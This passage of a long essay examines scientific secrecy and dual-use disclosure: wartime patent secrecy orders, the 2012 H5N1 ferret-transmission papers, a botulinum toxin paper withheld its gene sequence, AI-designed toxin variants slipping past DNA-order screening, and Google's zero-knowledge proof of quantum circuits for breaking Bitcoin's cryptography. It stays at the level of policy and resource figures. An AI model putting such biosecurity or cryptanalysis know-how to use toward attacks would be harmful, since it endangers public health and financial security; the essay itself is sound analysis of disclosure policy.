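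Physicists in Japan, Germany and elsewhere could then see Livermore's results in more detail. They had already duplicated some of the findings, so secrecy no longer protected those, and it had kept the American discoverers from publishing them first. Scientists abroad had also spent time and money finding out what Livermore's scientists already knew. Secrecy was partly intended to have that effect, but many of these scientists worked in allied countries.

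Nobody has measured how much faster the field moved after 1993. In 1990 the council's committee thought laboratories could achieve ignition by the end of the decade. Livermore achieved it in December 2022, 29 years after the declassification. Classification may have slowed the research, as the committee believed, but the physics and engineering were evidently much larger obstacles.

### What wartime orders did to invention

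The best measurements of the harm done by secrecy come from the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventions kept secret, and by the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, covering radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 8,475 of the applications through government archives and followed the 6,353 that had become patents by 1979. The study leaves out the atomic bomb project's patents, which stayed secret much longer.

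At the height of the war, the orders were hardly selective in some subjects. The office made about one in 25 of all applications secret, but one in three or four in computing and communications, which included radar, and more than half in a few narrower classes.

Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials picked the more important inventions. Secret patents went on to receive about 2.6 more citations from later patents than others of the same class and year, against an average of 4.6. Gross therefore uses the length of time that inventions stayed secret. Most of the orders ended together when the Patent Office lifted them in November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years and one filed in the spring of 1945 for a few months. If *S* is the share of secret patents that later patents cite, and *N* is the share for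 open patents of the same class and year, the effect of a shorter period of secrecy is

(*S*₁₉₄₅ − *N*₁₉₄₅) − (*S*₁₉₄₀ − *N*₁₉₄₀).

The first bracket compares patents from 1945 with one another, and the second does the same for 1940. Subtracting one from the other removes any advantage that secret patents had in both years. The result would be wrong if officials had become more selective during the war, but Gross finds little sign of this. Gross also checks the result against about 13,000 patents that officials reviewed for secrecy and left open, and finds no such pattern among them.

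For inventors without a government research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. Patents filed three or four years after an invention were less likely to cite it if it had been secret for a long time, but the difference faded in later years. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, though other inventors did eventually take up the hidden ideas.

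Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to patents from government research contractors. Contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to others, especially military suppliers, so their ideas may have kept circulating among the people most likely to build on them. Szilard's 1939 plan for laboratories to exchange unpublished manuscripts relied on the same principle.

Companies with a larger share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without government contracts. It is unclear from patent records whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross suspects that they did less research rather than switching to trade secrets, because large firms would have found it easier to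 switch but reacted less.

Secrecy also reduced sales for a time. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, America's largest chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

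To test whether the secrecy orders hid the technology, Gross tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words, either in the text of open patents or in the books that Google has scanned. Their use jumped as the orders ended and stayed higher. In the books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump.

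This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but weaker evidence that the orders kept them out, because military classification and wartime censorship were hiding many of the same subjects. It also doesn't show whether any inventions were stolen, since a Soviet agent with a copy of a secret radar design would not have left a trace in Google's books.

### The orders in force today

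When the war ended, the officials in charge of the programme worried that making it permanent would lead inventors to hide their work and would slow technical progress. Congress made it permanent anyway in 1951, reasoning that people invent weapons in peacetime too. The new law limited each secrecy order to a year unless an agency renewed it, and gave inventors a right to appeal.

The Patent Office had 6,543 secrecy orders in force in fiscal year 2025, according to Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the office's figures for the five years before that:

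| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

There is a reasonable case for these orders, because without them the patent system would publish working instructions for some weapons. They are also rare. Gross counts 1,171 new orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. Hansen has practised patent law for more than 25 years without encountering one. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who expected secrecy from the start and for whom an order mainly delays the patent. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024, and the NSA requested only two.

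Private inventors fare much worse. They received 76 of the 674 new orders in those five years, or about one in nine, and they may have had no idea that their work was sensitive. The list of subjects that the office screens for is secret. The latest version that outsiders can read dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can ask for compensation, but Nestor notes that a 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real". One reason, according to Hansen, is that the inventor has to prove the value of a product that the order may have kept off the market.

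Nestor also doubts that the orders work as well as they used to. An American inventor can publish an invention and still patent it by applying within a year, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions that allow this. The invention may therefore already be published when an order arrives. The orders may also violate the constitutional right to free speech, Nestor argues, because they forbid people to speak instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts have hardly considered the question because few inventors sue.

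The greatest difference from wartime is that orders now last longer. The Patent Office lifted an average of about one order in 380 each year between 2020 and 2024, so the yearly renewal seems close to automatic. Wartime orders delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, and later ones by less. Gross notes that longer secrecy could have had very different effects. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any inventions released from secrecy that year had since received a patent. The Patent Office had no record of one, though some owners may not have had time to obtain one.

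## Can a biology paper be published with its dangerous part removed?

An invention secrecy order hides a whole invention, but a scientific journal can print a paper's conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to do this with two papers on bird flu. By the end of June 2012, both journals had published the papers with the methods and data included.

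### The request to cut two papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had by then infected about 600 people and killed more than half of them, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether that could change. Their teams worked separately, both with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each showed that a few genetic changes could produce a virus that spreads through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans.

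Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an advisory panel that could not block publication. The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said in PBS NewsHour's *Fearing bioterrorism, government panel asks what research should be secret* that the board had looked at many cases over seven years and never before favoured restrictions.

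The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes the members' explanation among its official statements. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals. Publishing only the conclusion that it could would warn governments to prepare, and the members thought that publishing the methods would do more harm than good. In Bostrom's terms, they were willing to release the idea but not the data.

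Alberts and Philip Campbell, his counterpart at *Nature*, were willing to consider the cuts. But both wanted the missing details to reach the scientists who needed them, according to Science News' *Researchers, journals asked to censor data*. Those scientists included people tracking the virus in Asia, who might want to check whether the same changes were appearing in birds. The request therefore depended on a system for sharing the details with selected scientists, which the government did not have.

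On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, but the pause lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

### Why nobody could choose the readers

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both the full and the cut versions of the papers. They agreed that cutting the papers was not workable, for reasons given in the National Academies volume. Someone would have had to decide who qualified for the full text, send it securely to laboratories in many countries with different laws, and make sure they all kept it confidential. The participants did not think anyone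 could set this up quickly, and they considered the public health need urgent. They also noted that the experimenters had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed.

*Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no body was both able and willing to control distribution of the papers. One laboratory was Dutch, and the journals had readers everywhere. The US government could have tried to classify the papers, but that would have kept them from most of the foreign scientists who were supposed to receive them. Malakoff (2013), in *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away*, reports that editors and legal specialists were unsure whether the government could lawfully block publication in any other way.

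Even a lawful system might not have kept the secret for long. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 laboratories received the details and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking them. The secret would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting a year. With 20 laboratories the chance would be 82 per cent, but many of the people watching for a pandemic would not get the details. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had helped pay for the research, told PBS NewsHour that the information would probably get out eventually. He noted that the researchers had already presented part of the data at a scientific meeting, before they knew anyone would object.

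### The board changes its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data and methods, after some scientific clarifications.

One clarification was about how deadly Fouchier's virus was. *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), a report by the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, quotes a statement in which Alberts explained that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it from one another through the air. It had killed ferrets only when researchers gave them extremely high doses directly.

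The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' arguments in the vote. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not seem to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term. They also concluded from unpublished field data that knowing the specific changes could help health officials judge which viruses in nature were most worrying. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and become less willing to cooperate. This concern was serious because the researchers had obtained their original virus samples through an international sharing network.

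The minority thought Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling", because his virus still appeared as harmful as the natural strain. They doubted the health benefits would come soon, since existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. They thought health officials might even concentrate on the laboratory's changes and miss different ones in nature.

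In *One Study, Two Paths*, the board member Kenneth Berns explained the reversal more bluntly. He said the members "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. This was probably only part of the reason. If the majority had still thought the details as dangerous as they had in December, the lack of a distribution system would have been a reason to give them to nobody. The new evidence about the danger must have mattered too, at least to some members. Even so, 18 experts reading the same manuscript split two to one on whether it would help someone cause a pandemic.

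The philosopher Nicholas Evans thought the case for cutting the papers was stronger than many scientists acknowledged. In *Great Expectations*, he accepts that scientists need to check one another's results, but argues that vetted scientists could do this. He also sees an advantage in having fewer laboratories repeat the experiment, because each one adds another chance of an accidental escape. He adds that better surveillance and vaccines would mostly protect countries with good health systems, while a pandemic would do the most damage in countries without them. These are good arguments against treating openness as an absolute right. But Evans deliberately set aside whether censorship could be made to work, and it was rejected in Geneva on those practical grounds.

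### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a stronger legal power than the American board. It told Fouchier that, under rules meant to stop the spread of weapons, he needed an export licence to send his paper outside the European Union. NPR's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that Dutch officials had to act before Fouchier formally submitted the revised paper to *Science*, because the journal would then have a constitutional right to print it.

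The rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier said that his work was basic. But he had elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, as the Dutch biosecurity specialist Koos van der Bruggen noted in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier vowed to submit the paper without a licence, an offence punishable by up to six years in prison, but eventually applied for one under protest. The government granted it on 27 April 2012, a week after the NIH endorsed publication. The minister responsible cited the American decision among his reasons, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

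*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The details had remained unpublished for about nine months after the Malta conference, until the people holding them decided to release them.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether the government had been right. The judges said the centre had nothing to sue about because it had received its licence. In *Gain-of-Function Debate*, van der Bruggen (2015) told a United Nations meeting that August that the legal basis for licensing such papers was still unclear. It is also hard to see how a licence for a manuscript could cover what scientists say to one another at conferences, and Fouchier had announced his main result at one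 before any official intervened.

### A toxin without its gene sequence

Editors seldom receive such papers. Malakoff cites a 2008 study of 11 microbiology journals, which had received 16,000 manuscripts over five years. Only six raised concerns about misuse, and two of those went unpublished because their authors wanted to withhold details of their methods.

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on an apparently new type of botulinum toxin without the toxin's gene sequence, which authors normally have to put in a public database. Stephen Arnon, whose team at the California Department of Public Health had found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby, asked the journal to leave the sequence out. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team reported that existing antitoxins did not work against the new type. Casadevall, Enquist and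 colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had withheld part of a published paper for security reasons.

The journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, Branswell reports. The condition was sensible in principle, because the secrecy would end when people had a defence. But to develop or test one, researchers needed the bacterium that made the toxin, and Arnon was very slow to share it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, first asked him for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Officials from several agencies had also asked for it at a meeting in May 2012. That September, one of them emailed Arnon to say he was close to giving up on what might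 be a serious gap in the country's defences.

The same officials had not asked Arnon to hide the sequence. His department told journalists that they had, then admitted that this was wrong.

Researchers outside the government could neither check the discovery nor prepare for it. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories improve their tests, which could not identify patients poisoned by the new toxin. When he asked for it, Arnon suggested that he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, said that nobody could tell whether the new toxin was really new. One of the journal's reviewers had warned before publication that the paper would have little value for medicine or defence without the sequence. The reviewer agreed that releasing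 the sequence immediately was too risky, and suggested publishing everything a year or two later, after someone had developed countermeasures.

The toxin turned out to be much less alarming than the papers had suggested. CDC scientists found that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile neutralised it in mice and in nerve cells. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and the part that antibodies recognise was very similar to one of them (NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014)). Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess.

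Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. They knew about the CDC's early results, which made the sequence seem much less risky to release. Other researchers had to determine it again because Arnon's team had not shared its version.

Secrecy delayed the correction of the mistake about the antitoxin, though it did not cause the mistake. Once the CDC had the bacterium, it needed less than a year to show that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. If it had received the bacterium in 2011, it would probably have had the answer before the journal published anything. Instead, the journal announced a poison with no known antidote, news that could attract someone looking for a weapon. When Branswell asked Fouchier about the case, Fouchier wondered why the team had not waited until an antitoxin existed.

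Arnon's caution was still defensible given what he knew. If the antitoxin had been useless, few people would have wanted the sequence in a public database. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US biosecurity board, praised the team for recognising the risk and the journal for publishing a warning without the sequence. But he complained that vetted laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner and the sequence in confidence. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date for its release, so that scientists could not use security as an excuse to hold back their competitors.

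### A committee that holds the data

A third party of this kind now holds the sensitive data from a paper on artificial intelligence and DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for genes that code for dangerous proteins. AI design tools can alter a protein so that it may still work but its gene looks unfamiliar to the screening software. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to design variants of a known toxin and tested whether four companies' screening would catch them. Virtually all the variants got through, according to The Tech (2025). That October the researchers took a paper on this to a workshop, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

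The researchers used the delay to work with others in industry and government, improving the screening software and putting the new versions into use. Wittmann and his colleagues then published their findings in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) summarises their finding that thousands of AI-designed variants had escaped the original software. The secret had lasted about two years, and much of the defence was ready when it ended. Software companies handle security flaws in much the same way. The approach worked here because a few companies could install the repair, whereas bird flu had no comparable quick repair.

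The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to the paper's most sensitive material, which is not in the journal. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they may have it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes tiers that run from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the most hazardous software. A scientist can therefore get a summary without receiving the means to produce new variants.

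In 2012 no organisation would do this job for the bird flu papers. IBBIS has an easier job because the screening companies already had their fix and health officials did not urgently need the data to track an outbreak. The applicants are also likely to be a small group of specialists, so fewer people should be able to leak the data. But the committee cannot take back a file that an approved applicant has passed on, or stop someone with similar design tools from making their own variants, especially now that the paper has shown that the approach could work. It can still avoid giving such a person a ready-made collection.

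To judge whether the system works, we would need to know how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused and how long its decisions take. If the committee approves nearly everyone, the system offers little protection, but long delays would repeat the problem Rummel and Johnson had with the botulinum toxin. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the AI tools themselves.

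### Leaving the experiment undone

By the time a journal receives a dangerous result, several people already know it, and some may have described it to colleagues. If nobody does the experiment, there is no result to steal or leak. The NSABB members wrote in March 2012 that it would be better to identify dangerous research early than to argue over a finished manuscript.

Funding agencies can act early, because researchers must describe an experiment to get money for it. In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. One was that nature could plausibly produce such a virus. Another was that the researchers expected to share their findings widely. Officials had just learned how hard it was to remove the dangerous part of a paper, and under this condition they would not fund such an experiment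 if they expected to have to hide the result.

*Gain-of-function research* became the usual name for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, though the term strictly covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Epstein says this ambiguity complicated American policy for a decade. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, with exceptions for urgently needed work.

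Scientists disagreed about whether such a pause was wise. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively measured their risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were hard to measure because the results were often unexpected. The group was right that results are often unexpected, but they can also be dangerous in ways researchers didn't foresee.

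The health department adopted a new system for reviewing these experiments in December 2017, and the White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping the condition that nature could plausibly produce the virus. Without that condition, a laboratory could create a pandemic virus that would probably never have existed otherwise. The policy also applied only to government-funded research.

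On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The suspension had no fixed end date, but it was to last at least until the White House science office had revised or replaced the 2024 policy, which the order gave it 120 days to do. The order also called for a strategy to govern such research done without federal funding.

A suspension like this is less selective than cutting a few pages from a paper, because officials must rule out a whole class of experiments before they know which ones would produce a dangerous result. It can still let most of a field continue. Participants at the Geneva meeting supported continuing the suspension of the riskiest H5N1 experiments but insisted that other research on the virus should not stop.

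Funding rules can't screen out a result that nobody expected. David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, told Malakoff that in the 1990s scientists there had accidentally created a virus strain that resisted a possible treatment. They discussed what to do and then destroyed the whole experiment, and Franz did not remember anyone suggesting that they could publish it in *Science* or *Nature*.

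## Can a result be proved true without being revealed?

When Arnon's team withheld its toxin's gene sequence, other scientists could not check whether the toxin was new. Readers of a paper with details removed usually have to trust the authors about whatever is missing. Some sixteenth-century mathematicians avoided this problem by challenging their rivals to contests and solving difficult equations without explaining their methods. Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, mentions these contests in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* as a precedent for how Google announced a new mathematical result on 31 March 2026. He had never before seen anyone announce one that way.

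Google's quantum computing group found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer resources than previously thought. It published the size of computer the attack would need. It withheld the quantum circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would carry out, but published a zero-knowledge proof that they exist.

Bitcoin relies on *elliptic-curve cryptography*, a kind of public-key cryptography. Each owner signs payments with a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An ordinary computer might take billions of years to work out the secret number from the public key. In 1994 Peter Shor devised an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer find the secret number quickly. A thief with such a machine could spend other people's coins, and Bitcoin has no bank to reverse the payment. The same kind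 of cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and electronic passports. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could break it.

### Why Google published the numbers but not the circuits

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, describe two versions of the attack. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs 1,450 and 70 million. A *logical qubit* is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory that engineers would build from hundreds of physical qubits. A *Toffoli gate* is a resource-intensive operation, and the number of them largely determines how long the attack takes.

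The team estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, compared with about 9 million in an earlier estimate. The machine would need about 20 minutes, or as little as 9 if it did half the work before it was given a target. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to intercept one before it is recorded.

Craig Gidney, one of the team, had found the main improvement about a year before the secret came out. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, writes that he had published similar improvements before and expected to publish this one, but met objections that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, so the details could help attackers more than defenders. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. Gidney put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within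 years at more than 10 per cent but less than 50. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, write that Google also consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to adopt the same practice.

The team withheld the circuits for the same reason that researchers keep a software flaw secret until it is fixed. But elliptic-curve cryptography can't be fixed within a few months, because its users have to switch to new methods that quantum computers are not expected to break. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029 for the switch. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable. Some of these may never be moved, for example because their owners have lost the keys, and no embargo would be long enough to protect them.

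Defenders still need the numbers, because someone who thinks an attack would take 9 million physical qubits will probably feel able to wait longer than someone who thinks it would take half a million. Bitcoin's users also have to agree on a change before they can make it, and they have quarrelled over smaller ones. But publishing an alarming number without evidence can also do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. The team therefore wanted an estimate that sceptics could check for themselves.

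### What the proof covers

Google wrote a program that tests a circuit on 9,024 random inputs. The program derives these inputs from the circuit, so Google could not choose convenient ones in advance. It accepts the circuit only if the circuit gets every answer right and stays within stated limits on qubits and gates. The proof shows that Google has a circuit that the program accepted, and anyone can verify this without seeing the circuit.

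If a circuit gives a wrong answer for a fraction ε of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests is

(1 − ε)^9024.

If the circuit has an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that the tests miss every error is about 1 in 2^131, which is effectively zero. At 0.1 per cent it is about 1 in 8,300, which is high enough for a developer to exploit. The developer could keep making meaningless changes to the circuit, each of which produces a new set of tests, until one set missed the errors. The proof therefore shows only that the circuit is nearly always right. This is good enough for the attack, because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors. It would use the circuit 28 times, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent would spoil roughly 3 per cent of attempts.

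The proof covers only one step of the attack, although this step uses most of the computing resources and the total can be worked out from it by a well-known calculation. The proof doesn't cover the half-million physical qubits or the 9 minutes, which depend on assumptions about the hardware, such as an error rate of one in a thousand for each physical operation.

The team admitted that the wording of the proof revealed two general features of the circuits, but thought this was harmless because other researchers' published designs had the same features.

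### The forged proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's. It was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had exploited bugs in the program that tested the circuits and counted their gates, and had made no quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

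The forgery shows that a reader of such a proof has to trust the software instead of the scientists. The software was flawed for about two weeks, and during that time an outsider could not have told a real proof from a forged one. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the testing program with thorough instructions. A laboratory that wants people to believe its secret result therefore has to be unusually open about how it checked the result.

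Trail of Bits also argued that these proofs are no substitute for eventually publishing the details. Users can learn from a proof that they need to act, but other researchers can't improve a method they can't see.

### The same result, two months later

On 1 June 2026 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits almost the same size as Google's, with a full explanation and the code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports 1,192 qubits for the smaller circuit, against Google's 1,175, and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He wrote that he was following earlier papers in making his results fully reproducible, and that Google's arguments for secrecy were outside the scope of his paper. Gidney congratulated him the same day and confirmed that the key ideas were the same, though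 some details differed.

The secret lasted about a year after Gidney's discovery. Outsiders had no reason to think it existed for the first ten months, and it lasted only two more months after Google announced it. Schrottenloher's paper is explicitly a response to Google's, so the two groups were not working on the same problem by coincidence. His circuits were also better evidence for Google's estimate than the proof had been, because anyone could run and inspect them.

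The reproduction did no immediate harm because nobody has a computer that could run the circuits. Matt Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had said in March that it was alarmist to see an immediate risk in an algorithm for a machine that doesn't exist, according to Creative Collaboration's *Quantum computers need vastly fewer resources than thought to break vital encryption* (2026). If he is right, Google had little reason to hide the circuits, but if Google was right to worry, two months of secrecy was almost useless because it needed several years.

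### What an open contest added

On 30 May the company Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to design the most efficient circuit for the step that Google had kept secret. Gidney describes the contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper. An entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates it used, and the lowest score was best. The organisers published each accepted entry, and anyone could build on it.

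*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people took part and that the organisers accepted over 400 improvements in about eight weeks. By 26 July the best score had fallen by 86 per cent, from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion, which is about half of Google's 2.99 billion. Later entries lowered it to 1.26 billion. Other participants tried to use as few qubits as possible and reached 813, but circuits that small need hundreds of times as many gates.

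These scores make the contest look somewhat further ahead of Google than it was. The contest set an easier task, in which one of the two inputs is an ordinary known number, but a real attack would have to select that input inside the quantum computer. When the organisers adapted the winning circuit of 26 July to do this, its score rose to 1.96 billion, still about a third below Google's. Some entrants also lowered their scores by searching for favourable test inputs, as the formula above allows. The organisers examined 400 accepted changes and found that 19 did essentially nothing except exploit this. In a separate test, the adapted circuit gave correct answers on 99.8 per cent of 100,000 random inputs, but nobody has assembled and tested a complete attack.

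| Circuit for the main step | Qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits, March | 1,175 | 2.7 | No |
| Google, fewer gates, March | 1,425 | 2.1 | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits, June | 1,192 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates, June | 1,446 | 1.9 | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 | Yes |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for a real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 | Yes |
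| ECDSA.Fail, later entry | 1,321 | 0.95 | Yes |

Participants did much of this work with AI agents, mostly general-purpose coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The agents proposed, wrote and tested changes and recorded what had failed, often for long periods with little supervision. People usually chose the direction and decided when to abandon it. Most of the changes were small. Of the 400, 244 improved the circuit mainly by removing unnecessary work, and only two replaced one algorithm with another. But a few changes to the design brought disproportionately large gains.

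The agents do not seem to have found Google's key idea independently. Long and colleagues found no sign in the contest's records that any had, and entries using it appeared only after Schrottenloher's paper. Agents then quickly adopted and refined it. Their apparent failure to find the idea themselves is weak evidence about what agents can do, because the contest was only a few days old when he published and few people had joined. After July, one participant's agents helped combine older ideas into a substantially different design, the first in the contest to need fewer than a million Toffoli gates.

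Sreeram Kannan, who launched the contest, said that two students on his team had used AI agents to reproduce about 80 per cent of Google's advance in a weekend, according to Coinlive, but it is unclear how he measured this. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the company doubleAI used its own AI to design a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, although the two researchers in charge lacked deep expertise in quantum computing. Like Google, doubleAI withheld its circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof. Its score of 1.20 billion beat the best public score at the time, 1.49 billion, but a later contest entry narrowed the gap to about 5 per cent.

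### "You have to keep another"

Gidney had not expected Google's secret to last the year. He wrote that secrets are contagious, because to keep one "you have to keep another". Quantum circuits for very different purposes use the same basic parts, so an improvement in one circuit usually helps with others. In a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm, published four months before the announcement, his team had explained a technique that was also central to the hidden circuits. The team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could make the connection, and Schrottenloher did.

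This is the strongest argument against selective secrecy. To protect the circuits, Google would have had to withhold the earlier paper and any later paper that used the same technique. Other groups that found the technique would have had to do the same, and a laboratory that followed this reasoning far enough would end up closing the field.

The argument applies better to methods than to measurements. Papers on other materials would not have revealed Fermi's value for carbon, but Turner's idea about plutonium and Google's circuits both followed from work already published.

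Gidney thinks the circuits would have come out soon even without the earlier paper. Announcing that a secret result exists attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide attention could multiply the number of people working on one problem by a hundred. In the simple model of rediscovery, a hundred times as many equally capable searchers would cut a secret's expected lifetime to a hundredth. The real effect would be smaller because most newcomers are less capable than the specialists.

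Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Google had said that a better circuit existed and had also given the exact numbers of qubits and gates to aim for. Aaronson had written in April that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew there was one.

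A zero-knowledge proof also identifies someone who knows the secret. Gidney points out that once code-breaking quantum computers exist, criminals or governments would know whom to threaten for the method. He concludes that researchers "should just publish openly".

Schrottenloher had both the announcement and the earlier paper, so we can't tell from this one case how much each mattered. A result with no published clues might stay hidden for longer after such a proof. But Google's specialists knew about the clue and still went ahead, and a laboratory that knows its field less well could easily miss one.

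### Would complete silence have worked better?

In *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Marin Ivezic (2026), a consultant on quantum security, expects governments and company lawyers to draw the opposite lesson to Gidney's and blame partial disclosure. (A CRQC, or cryptographically relevant quantum computer, could break the codes people actually use.) Google had given outsiders precise targets, a trail of earlier papers and a reason to read them, whereas a laboratory that says nothing gives them no such reason. Ivezic thinks complete openness and complete silence can both last. He would prefer openness, but thinks most of the pressure on companies now favours silence. He has heard rumours that some companies are already withholding results, but says he can't verify them.

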